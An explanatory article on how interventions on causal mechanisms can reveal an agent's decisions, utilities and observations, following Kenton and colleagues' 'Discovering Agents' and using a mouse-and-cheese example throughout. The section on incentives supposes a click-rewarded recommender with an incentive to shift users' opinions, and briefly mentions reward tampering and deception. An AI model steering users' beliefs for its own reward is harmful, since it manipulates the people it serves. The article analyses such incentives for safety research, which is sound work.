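# Identifying decisions and observations when discovering agents in causal models

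## What are decisions, observations and utilities in a causal model?

A causal model describes a system as a set of variables and the influences between them. Scientists use such models to predict how a system will behave, especially after someone changes part of it. These models are usually drawn as graphs, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. For a mouse looking for cheese, one arrow runs from the mouse's initial direction to its final position, and another runs from that position to whether it gets the cheese. For a thermostat, arrows run from the room's temperature to the sensor and from the sensor to the heater. For a trained neural network, arrows run from the inputs, through the layers, to the output.

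These arrows show which variables influence which others, but they don't show which variable, if any, is a decision. Someone who saw only the mouse's graph, without the variable names, could not tell that the first variable is the mouse's decision and the last is what it wants. With the thermostat and the network, it is not even obvious that any variable is a decision.

Researchers who model agents have mostly specified the agents' choices and goals by hand. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes identifying them by experiment. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would pick another price if its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were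 wider, so the rock is not an agent. Researchers in a separate tradition, based on the idea of a Markov blanket, label the variables at a system's boundary "active" or "sensory" from the pattern of influences alone.

### Structural causal models and interventions

Kenton and colleagues work with structural causal models. In such a model each variable has an equation, which computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term of its own:

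V = f(direct causes of V, noise of V)

The model also includes a probability distribution over the noise terms, which are the only source of randomness in the system. The graph has an arrow from W to V exactly when the equation for V depends on the value of W.

The smallest example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. D is the direction the mouse sets off in, left or right, and X is its new position. The floor is icy, so X matches D with probability 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slips into the opposite square. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The graph is D → X → U. The noise in the equation for X determines whether the mouse slips, and the noise in the equation for U determines where the cheese is on that trial.

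A mouse that sets off to the right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. It either reaches the right and finds the cheese there, or slips to the left and finds the cheese there. If it sets off to the left, the probability is 0.30.

An intervention replaces the equation of one variable and leaves the others unchanged. The simplest kind sets the variable to a constant. For example, lifting the mouse and putting it down in the left-hand square is the intervention do(X = left). The direction the mouse had set off in then no longer matters, and the chance of cheese is 0.1. A "soft" intervention replaces the equation with a different rule instead of a constant. For example, gritting the ice could change the rule for X so that the mouse goes where it meant to with probability 0.95.

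Forcing a variable to a value is different from seeing it take that value. Suppose the mouse picks its direction by the toss of a coin. Seeing it in the left-hand square raises the probability that it set off to the left from 0.5 to 0.75, whereas putting it there leaves that probability at 0.5. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) treats seeing and doing as the first two layers of a hierarchy, with questions about what would have happened otherwise as the third. The method in *Discovering Agents* needs the second layer, doing, because it takes the results of interventions as its input.

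A Markov blanket of a group of variables is a set of other variables that, once known, makes the group statistically independent of everything else in the model. According to *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), the blanket in a graph without loops consists of the group's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In the mouse's graph, the blanket of D is just X, because anyone who knows where the mouse landed learns nothing more about the cheese from the way it set off.

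### Game graphs

A game graph is a causal graph in which squares mark decisions, diamonds mark utilities (the quantities an agent is trying to make large) and circles mark all other variables, called chance variables. If there are several agents, colours show which decisions and utilities belong to each one. These conventions come from influence diagrams, which analysts traditionally used to help people make better decisions. *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gave the multi-agent version a causal interpretation, so that it supports interventions as well as predictions. In the mouse's game graph, D is a square, X is a circle and U is a diamond.

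Formally, a decision differs from other variables in having no equation. The agent instead supplies a decision rule, which maps what it observes to what it does, possibly with some randomness. Once every decision has a rule, the game graph becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and one can compute each agent's expected utility. A single agent that plays optimally picks the rule with the highest expected utility, which for the mouse is to go right. With several agents, the standard assumption is an equilibrium, where each agent's rule is a best response to the others' rules.

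*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines a utility as a function of the other variables rather than as a node. The paper justifies this with an example of two agents, one of which wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and the other as few as possible. If their utilities were nodes, they would constrain each other by logic rather than by cause, and it would make no sense to intervene on one while leaving the other alone. This seems right as a general point, but drawing the utility as a node does no harm in the mouse's case, where there is only one utility and "gets the cheese" is easy to think of as an event in the world.

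In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) call the direct causes of a decision its observations, whatever their node type, so there is no fourth shape for observations. An arrow into a decision, called an "information link" and usually drawn as a dotted line, means that the agent has access to the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it decides. A variable is therefore an observation only in relation to a particular decision.

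Whether a variable is an observation depends on which decision is meant. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to offer the worker a job, using an automated system whose only input is the worker's education. The worker's temperament is a chance variable. It is an observation for the worker's decision, since workers know whether they are lazy, but not for the firm's. Going to university is the worker's decision and also an observation for the firm's decision.

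An agent also need not use everything it observes. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Gender carries no information about the grade in their example, so an optimal predictor can ignore it, but it is still an observation because it is available to the predictor.

The mouse observes nothing in this sense because D has no direct causes. If it could smell which side the cheese was on before it moved, the graph would need another variable for the cheese's location, with an information link into D. The mouse could then follow the decision rule "go towards the smell" and would get the cheese with probability 0.75, failing only when it slipped.

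### Mechanisms, and changes an agent can adapt to

Even the mouse without a sense of smell presumably goes right because the cheese is usually there. That is a fact about how the trials work in general, not a value D could depend on within a single trial, so it needs a different kind of variable.

Hammond and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues after them, give every ordinary variable a partner called a mechanism variable, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The ordinary variables they call object-level. In the mouse's case:

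| Object-level variable | Its mechanism variable |
|---|---|
| D, the direction the mouse sets off in | the mouse's decision rule |
| X, where it ends up | how slippery the ice is (0.75) |
| U, whether it gets the cheese | how often the cheese is on the right (0.9) |

A mechanised causal graph shows both levels and can have arrows from one mechanism to another. Much of the work on causality assumes that such arrows do not exist. This is reasonable for physical laws, since altitude affects air temperature in the same way whether a country is mostly mountains or mostly plains. But an agent's decision rule can depend on other mechanisms. If the cheese moves permanently to the left and the mouse learns of it, the mouse's decision rule changes, so an arrow runs from the cheese mechanism to that rule. Hammond and colleagues draw arrows like this in games whose decisions are already labelled. Kenton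 and colleagues start without the labels and use the arrows between mechanisms as evidence for where the labels belong.

All this depends on whether the agent can take a change into account. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention "pre-policy" if the agent knows about it before choosing a decision rule, and "post-policy" if the rule is already in place and the agent cannot revise it. Suppose the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1. A mouse that can adapt switches to going left and still gets the cheese 70% of the time, while a mouse stuck with its old rule keeps going right and gets it 30% of the time.

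A pre-policy change is an intervention on a mechanism variable, and a post-policy change is an intervention on an object-level variable. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining repeated trials in which an experimenter puts the mouse in the three squares and the mouse can learn only from earlier trials. Moving the cheese in every trial is an intervention on the mechanism, and the experimenter records the new decision rule once the mouse's behaviour has settled. Moving the cheese in one trial, after learning is over, is an object-level intervention, and the mouse cannot respond to it.

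With more than one agent, a secret change can have different results from an announced one. In the job-market example, a worker gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. Half of all workers are hard-working. If somebody sends the worker to university regardless of temperament and the firm doesn't know, the firm keeps its existing rule. If that rule was to hire graduates, the worker gets 3.5 on average. But there is also an equilibrium in which nobody goes to university and the firm would reject any graduate, and there the worker gets −1.5 on average. If the firm knows about the change in advance, this second outcome can't occur. The firm can't infer temperament from a degree, so it hires the graduate, because hiring gives it 0.5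 on average and rejecting gives it −0.5.

"Before" and "after" can mislead here. Hammond and colleagues point out that the difference is what information the agents have when they choose their rules, not the order of events in the game.

### What depends on the labels

Much of the interest in game graphs comes from AI safety, where researchers use them to work out what a system has an incentive to do. Everitt and colleagues consider an algorithm that recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The worry is that the algorithm might push people towards opinions that make their clicks easier to predict.

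To study this, they define an "instrumental control incentive". Roughly, an agent has one on a variable if its decision's effect on that variable, taken separately from the decision's other effects, changes its utility. They then prove that, in a graph with a single decision, such an incentive is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility. Here the path runs from posts to opinions to clicks, so the recommender may have an incentive to change people's opinions.

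The test requires a path that starts at a decision (a square) and ends at a utility (a diamond). Suppose the recommender's graph keeps every arrow, but the posts become a chance variable, as they would be if someone had printed them in a fixed order years ago. The test then finds no incentive to influence anything, because there is no decision for a path to start from, even though the posts influence opinions as strongly as before.

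Other work also depends on the labels. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) mention applications of these models to systems that tamper with their own reward, and to definitions of honesty, deception and manipulation. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of incentive analysis descriptive because the analysis takes a causal graph as given and derives the agent's incentives from it.

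Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst must already know the causal relationships, but add that in a designed system these often follow from the design. This is a fair reply for the arrows but less convincing for the labels. As Kenton and colleagues note, advanced reinforcement-learning systems (which learn by trial and error from a reward) can consist of several components that are not agents individually. Training can also run through several phases with different goals, and an agent can emerge from the whole. An engineer could know every connection in such a system and still be unsure which node to label as a decision.

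## How do interventions on mechanisms reveal decisions and utilities?

An engineer who doesn't know which node in a system is the decision can run experiments to look for it. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their full set of decision rules) if their actions influenced the world differently. To test for this, the engineer changes how part of the world works, gives the system a chance to learn about the change, and checks whether its behaviour adapts.

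The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems "moved by reasons". A wind-up toy that always rolls to the right, over the same ice, would reach the cheese just as often as the mouse does, but moving the cheese would not change which way the toy rolls. Someone who watched the toy and the mouse only with the cheese in its usual place could not tell them apart.

Kenton and colleagues make a similar point against an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which counts a system as an agent if assuming that it pursues an objective gives a much shorter description of its behaviour. They object that an objective can't shorten the description in very simple cases, because "always goes right" is already about as short as a description can be. The definition also considers only what a system actually does, so they think it may count as agents things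 that do the right thing by accident, such as the toy or the rock that blocks a pipe.

### Changing one variable at a time

In the method's two main steps, Algorithm 1 turns the results of interventions into a mechanised causal graph with some of its arrows marked as "terminal", and Algorithm 2 uses those marks to identify the decisions and utilities. In the mouse example, Algorithm 1 works with D, X, U and their three mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues write a mechanism with a tilde, so D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, X̃ is how slippery the ice is, and Ũ is how often the cheese is on the right. The algorithm's input doesn't label D as a decision or U as a utility.

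To find out whether a variable W directly affects another variable V, the experimenter forces all the other variables to fixed values, tries different values of W, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If Y stands for all the other variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from W to V when there are values y, w and w′ such that

P(V | do(Y = y, W = w)) ≠ P(V | do(Y = y, W = w′))

Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out causal discovery. It always recovers the right graph, even one with loops, because it does little more than apply the definition of an arrow. Fixing the other variables separates direct from indirect influence. The mouse's direction affects whether it gets the cheese, but only by changing where the mouse ends up. If the experimenter forces X to be the left-hand square, changing D has no effect on U, so the algorithm draws no arrow from D to U.

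The same procedure works on mechanisms. Let p be the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it set off towards, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. Then

P(cheese | sets off right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

P(cheese | sets off left) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

and the advantage of going right is the difference between them, which simplifies to (2p − 1)(2q − 1). With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the advantage is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If the experimenter keeps the ice as it is and lowers q to 0.1, it becomes 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. The decision rule flipped when only the cheese's mechanism changed, so there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃.

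Now suppose q stays at 0.9 and the experimenter changes the ice, lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slides into the square opposite the one it was heading for. The advantage of going right is again −0.40, and the mouse does better by setting off to the left and sliding right. So there is an arrow from X̃ to D̃ as well.

Only some changes to a mechanism would reveal these arrows. Gritting the ice, so that p rises to 0.95, increases the chance of cheese from 0.70 to 0.86. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces it to 0.55. In both cases, right is still the better direction, so an experimenter who tried only these two changes would conclude that the mouse's rule doesn't depend on p or q. The algorithm therefore has to test all the available settings, and it draws an arrow if the mouse's rule changes in any of them.

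There are no arrows from D̃ to X̃ or Ũ, because training the mouse to go left every time doesn't change how slippery the ice is or where the cheese is. In total, the algorithm finds seven arrows. Two join object-level variables (D → X and X → U), three connect the mechanisms to their own variables, and two run between mechanisms (X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃).

The placing of the cheese affects the mouse's decision rule through the mouse's experience of earlier trials. The arrow between them counts as direct only because those trials are not in the graph. Kenton and colleagues explain this kind of arrow with an algorithm that repeatedly picks an arm of a slot machine. The machine's payout odds affect the reward in the first round, and that reward affects how the algorithm picks an arm in the second. If the modeller leaves the first round's choice and reward out of the graph, an arrow runs straight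 from the odds to the second round's rule. Merging the two rounds' mechanisms then gives an ordinary mechanised graph.

To measure a decision rule, the experimenter watches many trials after the mouse's behavior has settled. Kenton and colleagues note that an exact measurement would take infinitely many trials.

Before marking any arrows as terminal, Algorithm 1 checks that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism pointing to it and that no object-level variable points to a mechanism. If either condition fails, the algorithm stops with an error. It takes the division into mechanisms and object-level variables as given. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises this, arguing that one can write the same model with or without mechanism variables.

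### Two tests for a terminal edge

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse presumably cares about the cheese and not which square it stands in. To distinguish what the mouse cares about from what it doesn't, Kenton and colleagues cut links between object-level variables and check which responses remain.

They cut a link with a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable ignores its object-level causes. In symbols, where Pa(V) stands for the direct causes of V:

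P(V | Pa(V), do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = P(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ))

For example, the experimenter could carry the mouse to the right-hand square on every trial, whichever way it set off. X then no longer depends on D. As with any intervention on a mechanism, this has to be a lasting change that the mouse can learn about.

An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it passes a test on W, the possible utility, and a test on V, the possible decision:

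- Utility test: after the experimenter makes everything downstream of W ignore W, Ṽ still responds to changes in W̃. It is enough that this happens under one way of making the cut.
- Decision test: after the experimenter makes everything downstream of V ignore V, Ṽ no longer responds to changes in W̃. This has to hold under every way of making the cut.

An arrow that passes the utility test shows that W matters for its own sake, not just for what it leads to. One that passes the decision test shows that V adapts because of its effects. In the discussion under Kenton and colleagues' online summary of the paper, Roman Leventov pointed out that the paper's informal wording of the decision test is confusing. The wording suggests that the rule should keep responding after the cut, but the formal definition requires it to stop.

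The arrow from Ũ to D̃ passes both tests. The utility test requires no cut because nothing is downstream of U, and the mouse's rule flips as before when q falls from 0.9 to 0.1. For the decision test, the experimenter cuts D off from X by carrying the mouse to the right-hand square on every trial. The mouse now gets the cheese 90% of the time when q is 0.9 and 10% of the time when q is 0.1, whichever direction it chooses. It therefore has no reason to change direction when q changes, and its rule stays the same.

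The arrow from X̃ to D̃ fails the utility test because it disappears when the experimenter cuts X off from U. To do this, the experimenter gives the mouse cheese on half of the trials, regardless of where it ends up. Lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 still changes where the mouse lands, but its chance of cheese is 0.5 either way, so the mouse does not change its rule. If the mouse also liked the right-hand square for a reason other than cheese, such as warmth, it would still have a reason to compensate for the ice, and the arrow would remain.

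In the mouse example, the utility test already removes the only arrow that needs removing, so a recommender system better shows why the decision test is necessary. The system aims to maximise the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than the user's actual clicks. Suppose the designers trained this model on past user data. If people reacted to posts differently, the trained model would predict clicks differently, so an arrow runs from the mechanism for people's opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks. That arrow doesn't make the number of predicted clicks a decision. It fails the decision test because nothing in the graph is downstream of predicted clicks, so there is nothing to cut, and their mechanism still responds to changes in how people react.

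### From terminal edges to agents

Algorithm 2 needs no further experiments. It labels V a decision and W a utility if a terminal edge runs from W̃ to Ṽ, and it labels every other variable a chance variable. For the mouse, the only terminal edge runs from Ũ to D̃, so D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable. This matches the game graph a person would have drawn by hand. In a chain of purely physical causes, no mechanism responds to any other, so the algorithm finds no terminal edges and no agents.

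The terminal edge runs from the mechanism of U to the rule for D, which is the opposite direction from D's effect on U. Kenton and colleagues connect this with Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future. For the mouse, that model would be what it has learned about where the cheese tends to be.

The algorithm also determines the number of agents. It assigns two variables to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects their mechanisms, whichever way the edges point. For example, Kenton and colleagues consider a system that makes two moves in a row, each of which a human can override. Terminal edges run from one utility to both decision rules, so the algorithm assigns both decisions to a single agent.

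In Kenton and colleagues' analysis, an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, contains two agents. The actor picks an action A. The critic supplies Q, which estimates the reward for each action. The action affects the state S of the environment, which determines the reward R. They model the actor as maximising Y, the critic's score for the chosen action, and the critic as maximising W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the score matches the actual reward. One terminal edge runs from the mechanism of Y to the actor's rule, and another runs from the mechanism of W to the critic's rule. No terminal edge joins the two pairs, so they form separate agents.

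This example also shows why it matters to hold everything else fixed. If the environment starts to respond to actions differently, the critic's best scores change, so there is an arrow from S̃ to the critic's rule. There is no arrow from S̃ to the actor's rule, because an actor that follows the critic's scores behaves the same way unless those scores change. If the experimenter let the critic relearn during this test, the actor's behaviour would change too, and the algorithm would wrongly draw an arrow from S̃ to the actor's rule.

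### The five assumptions

Under fairly mild conditions, the method finds every decision, but it may also label other variables as decisions. The model must include a utility that the decision affects, or at least a variable on the path from the decision to a utility, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. Some mechanism interventions must also change the agent's best policy, and they must be carried out so that the agent can respond to them.

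To guarantee a completely correct game graph, Kenton and colleagues need five stronger assumptions. The abstract of the journal version, reprinted by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, makes the qualification explicit: the algorithm discovers agents only for a given set of variables and under certain assumptions. In plain words, these are:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities hang together, and stay apart from other agents'. Suppose one links a decision to a utility of the same agent whenever it can affect that utility without going through another of the agent's utilities. The groups that result must match the agents one for one, and each must contain at least one decision and one utility.
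2. Agents always respond optimally. After any mechanism intervention, every agent does the best it can in every situation that could arise, given what the other agents do. (Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium.)
3. Agents break ties consistently. Each has a fixed ranking of decision rules, and picks the highest-ranked one if several are equally good.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
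5. By intervening on a variable's mechanism, the experimenter can make the variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The second assumption implies that agents find out about each intervention, actually try to maximise the variables marked as utilities, and use their information properly. A real mouse that learns slowly, or whose behaviour never quite settles, does not satisfy it.

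Theorem 1 states that if a system satisfies all five, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers its true game graph, including the arrows, the node types and the grouping into agents.

The main part of the proof shows that the method finds every decision. By assumption 1, a path runs from any decision D to some utility U of the same agent. By assumption 5, the experimenter can make each variable on this path copy the one before it, so that U equals D, and ensure that no variable off the path responds to D. If D is either 0 or 1, the agent now gets 1 by choosing D = 1 and 0 by choosing D = 0, so by assumption 2 it chooses 1. When the experimenter then inverts the rule for U, so that U = 1 − D, the agent switches to 0, even if the experimenter has cut U off from everything downstream. The edge from Ũ to D̃ therefore passes the utility test.

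In the mouse's case, the wire is a floor with no ice (p = 1) and cheese that is always on the right (q = 1). Inverting the rule for U means always putting the cheese on the left. The original numbers, 0.70 and 0.30, were enough to flip the mouse's rule. But the proof has to work for any system, including ones where a decision normally makes only a slight difference, so the experimenter may need to be able to set mechanisms to extremes.

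If the experimenter cuts D off from everything downstream, all decision rules give the same expected utility. By assumption 3, the agent then keeps the same rule whatever happens to Ũ, so the edge passes the decision test. Without this assumption, a mouse that the experimenter carries to the same square on every trial could switch from right to left for no reason when the cheese moves. The experimenter would mistake the switch for a response to the cheese and wrongly conclude that the edge was not terminal.

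To show that the method finds no false utilities, suppose a terminal edge runs from W̃ to Ṽ although W is not a utility. By assumption 4, V must be a decision. By assumptions 2 and 3, an agent changes its rule only if the change in W̃ affects the expected utility of its options. But the experimenter has fixed all the other mechanisms and cut W off from everything downstream, so W̃ can affect only W. Since W is not a utility, expected utility stays the same and the agent keeps its rule, which contradicts the existence of the edge.

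The proof that the method finds no false decisions is much shorter, because assumption 4 is that only decisions have incoming terminal edges. This part of the theorem seems the least informative, since the assumption is so close to the conclusion.

Kenton and colleagues present assumption 4 as a weak version of the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent. It is weaker because it allows non-terminal arrows into things that are not decisions, such as the arrow into the recommender's predicted clicks.

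The terminal edges are now exactly the links in assumption 1, reversed, so the connected groups match the agents. Assumption 5 also makes the arrows into decisions detectable, because the experimenter can impose a decision rule that uses everything the agent observes.

When there are several agents, Kenton and colleagues' theorem also needs the equations for the mechanisms to have exactly one solution, which they assume. Without this assumption, there may be several solutions or none, because two agents' rules can each depend on the other's. Hammond and colleagues instead allow an agent to have several rational responses to the same circumstances, so a game can have more than one outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues return to using functions, so the other mechanisms completely determine each agent's rule.

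### From a game graph back to mechanisms

Algorithm 3 goes in the opposite direction. It takes a labelled game graph and determines which arrows between mechanisms the system should have. This requires no experiments, so a researcher can draw a game graph by hand, use the algorithm to list what each decision rule should respond to, and then check parts of the list against the real system.

The algorithm uses strategic relevance, a concept from *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001). A decision D strategically relies on a decision D′ if the agent making D needs to know the rule for D′ to find the best rule for D. In the paper's example, Alice is thinking of poisoning a tree in Bob's yard because it blocks her view of the ocean. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree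 doctor. Alice needs to know how Bob would respond to a sick tree, because his response affects whether the poison would work. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's rule, because once he can see how sick the tree is, its chance of dying no longer depends on whether she poisoned it.

Koller and Milch show how to check this from the graph alone. They add a dummy cause to D′ to represent its rule, then check whether the dummy could carry any information about the utilities downstream of D, given D and everything the agent observes. Kenton and colleagues apply the same check to every variable, not just decisions. In the mouse's graph, a dummy cause of X can affect U through X, and a dummy cause of U can affect U directly, so both X̃ and Ũ get an arrow to D̃. The algorithm marks the arrow from Ũ as terminal because U is one of the mouse's utilities and D can affect it without going through another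 utility.

The graphical check alone shows only that the dependence exists for some choice of probabilities and utilities. The dependence might not appear with a particular system's values, but under Assumption 5 the experimenter can choose values that make it appear.

Which arrows belong in the graph also depends on what counts as rational. In Hammond and colleagues' job-market example, workers know their own temperament. If they must act optimally in every situation, as assumption 2 requires, the proportion of lazy workers doesn't affect the worker's rule. It can affect the rule under the looser standard of a best response, which only requires doing well on average. For example, if no workers are lazy, any plan for what a lazy worker would do counts as a best response.

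For game graphs that satisfy the five assumptions, applying Algorithm 3 and then Algorithm 2 returns the original graph. But going from a mechanised graph to a game graph and back can lose information. In the recommender example, a game graph can't represent the arrow from the mechanism for people's opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, so Algorithm 3 can't restore it. Kenton and colleagues therefore prove that this second round trip returns the original graph only for graphs in which every mechanism with an incoming arrow also has an incoming terminal edge.

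### How many tests it takes

With N variables, including mechanisms, there are N(N − 1) ordered pairs to test. The mouse example has six variables, which give 6 × 5 = 30 pairs. Someone who already trusts the division into mechanisms and object-level variables needs to test only the six pairs between object-level variables and the six between mechanisms.

In the discussion under the online summary by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. This estimate counts each pair of variables as one test, but a pair can take many experiments. One comparison can show that there is an arrow, but to show that there is none, the experimenter has to try every combination of values for the other variables. If all six of the mouse's variables had just two possible values, there would be 2⁴ = 16 combinations for each pair and up to 480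 comparisons in total. A system with ten object-level variables and ten mechanisms has 380 pairs. If each of those twenty variables had two possible values, there would be 262,144 combinations for each pair, and the total could reach almost 100 million comparisons.

Even this figure is too low, because mechanisms usually have more than two possible values. A two-valued variable with one two-valued cause can depend on it in four deterministic ways. With three such causes there are 256 ways, and with five there are over four billion. After each change to a mechanism, the experimenter also has to wait for the agents to learn about it and for their behavior to settle again. The experimenter must also run the two tests for terminal edges on every arrow between mechanisms.

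Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-out discovery is not the most efficient method, and suggest a faster one for the object-level variables, which never form loops. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows that if there are no loops and no hidden common causes, N − 1 experiments are enough when each randomises one variable. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, about log₂(N) + 1 are enough. For ten variables, that means nine experiments with the first method and four with the second. The second method needs fewer because each experiment randomises about half of the variables, chosen so that for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable and not the other. Each experiment is a whole randomised study, with enough data to show which variables are independent,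 so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the 380 pairs.

Mechanisms can form loops, for example when two firms each set prices in response to the other's pricing rule. Loops make experiments harder to design because passive data may not even show which variables have an arrow between them (Mokhtarian and Salehkaleybar, 2022). Their paper, *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models*, gives a method that works with loops and comes close to the smallest possible number of experiments in the worst case. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) reports that only a handful of papers deal with this problem. It also notes that if the number of variables each experiment can change is limited, the 2022 method needs that limit to be roughly as large as the largest group of variables that all influence one another. An experimenter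 using this method on many agents that all adapt to each other would have to control nearly all of their decision rules at once.

Kenton and colleagues think automatic discovery is most promising where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. Kenton also suggested merging variables to have fewer of them, although this can change which ones count as decisions. Tom Everitt, a co-author, responded to doubts about the effort required by saying that automatic discovery was never the main purpose. He sees the value in being able to run the experiment in principle, which gives disputes about the right graph a definite meaning. This fits the paper's own examples, which are based on what an optimal agent would do rather than on measurements of a real system.

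More recently, Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, try to detect agents without changing any mechanisms. They start from a causal model of the world without the agent and look for patterns in the data that the model can't explain. In their example, the weather and a heater both affect a room's temperature, and neither affects the other. If the heater is on exactly when the weather is bad, and the room is always warm, they infer that someone is operating the heater in response to what the temperature would otherwise be. This needs far less experimenting, but the researcher must already know how the system behaves when no agent interferes. A simple thermostat would also produce the same data as a person at the switch, and to tell them apart, the researcher would have to change what the heater does and see whether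 whatever controls it adapts.

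## How can an experiment show what a decision-maker observes?

Kenton and colleagues find information links, the arrows into a decision from what the agent observes, with the same leave-one-out test they use for all other arrows. But an agent can ignore something it observes, and then changing that variable doesn't change what the agent does. To find such links, the experimenter has to replace the agent's decision rule with other rules, including ones the agent would never choose.

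### A mouse with a poor sense of smell

Suppose the mouse can smell the cheese before it sets off, but the smell points to the correct side only 60% of the time. The graph needs two more variables: C, the side the cheese is on, and O (for odour), the side the smell points to. The cheese is on the right in 90% of trials, and the ice is as slippery as before.

On 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of trials, the cheese is on the right but the mouse smells it on the left. On 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of trials, the cheese is on the left and the mouse smells it there. So

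P(cheese on the right | smells left) = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) ≈ 0.86

After a "right" smell, the probability is 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93. The right-hand side is the better choice after either smell, so the best rule is to go right and ignore the smell.

Someone who only watched this mouse would see it go right every time and find no link between smell and direction. Spraying cheese scent on the left wouldn't reveal one either, because the mouse would still go right. This intervenes on the correct variable but fails because the mouse's rule doesn't use smell.

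Kenton and colleagues address this in two sentences of their main proof. They assume that the experimenter can impose any deterministic rule on the agent. The experimenter can therefore choose a rule that uses everything the agent observes, which makes every information link show up as an ordinary causal arrow. In the mouse example, the experimenter could impose the rule "follow the smell", perhaps by training the mouse separately with a reward for doing so. The mouse then goes left or right depending on where the scent is, so the algorithm draws an arrow from O to D.

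With two possible smells and two directions, there are four deterministic rules:

| Rule | Chance of cheese if it is on the right 90% of the time | Chance of cheese if it is on the right 50% of the time | Reveals the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 0.70 | 0.50 | No |
| Always go left | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
| Follow the smell | 0.55 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Go away from the smell | 0.45 | 0.45 | Yes |

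If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse does best by following the smell, and its ordinary behaviour then reveals the link without any imposed rule. The smell is worth following only if the cheese is on the right between 40% and 60% of the time. Outside that range, the cheese's usual location is a better guide. So whether the mouse's ordinary behaviour reveals the link depends on where the experimenter tends to put the cheese, even though the mouse's sense of smell is the same in every case.

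The imposed rule also helps show what the mouse doesn't observe. If the experimenter fixes the smell and moves the cheese to the other side, the mouse's direction stays the same. There is therefore no arrow from C to D under this rule, or under any other rule the mouse could follow using only its nose.

### Inputs that are available, used or worth having

The smell is available to the mouse in both columns of the table, but the best rule uses it only in the second. A further question is how much an input is worth. Decision analysts measure this with the value of information, a concept that goes back to Ronald Howard in 1966. It is the difference between two quantities:

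value of W for D = (best expected utility if D can depend on W) − (best expected utility if it can't)

*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which an agent earns 1 for correctly calling a coin flip. If the agent sees the coin first, it always earns 1. Otherwise it earns 0.5 on average, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5.

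When the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, the smell has zero value of information for the mouse, even though the mouse observes it. When the cheese is there half the time, the smell's value is 0.05. Things the mouse can't observe can also have value. In the 90% case, seeing where the cheese was would raise the mouse's chance of getting it from 0.70 to 0.75, so the cheese's location has a value of 0.05.

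An agent can also use an input that isn't worth using. A mouse that relied on smell in the 90% case would get the cheese 55% of the time instead of 70%. Kenton and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents respond optimally, but a badly trained animal or program could easily use such an input.

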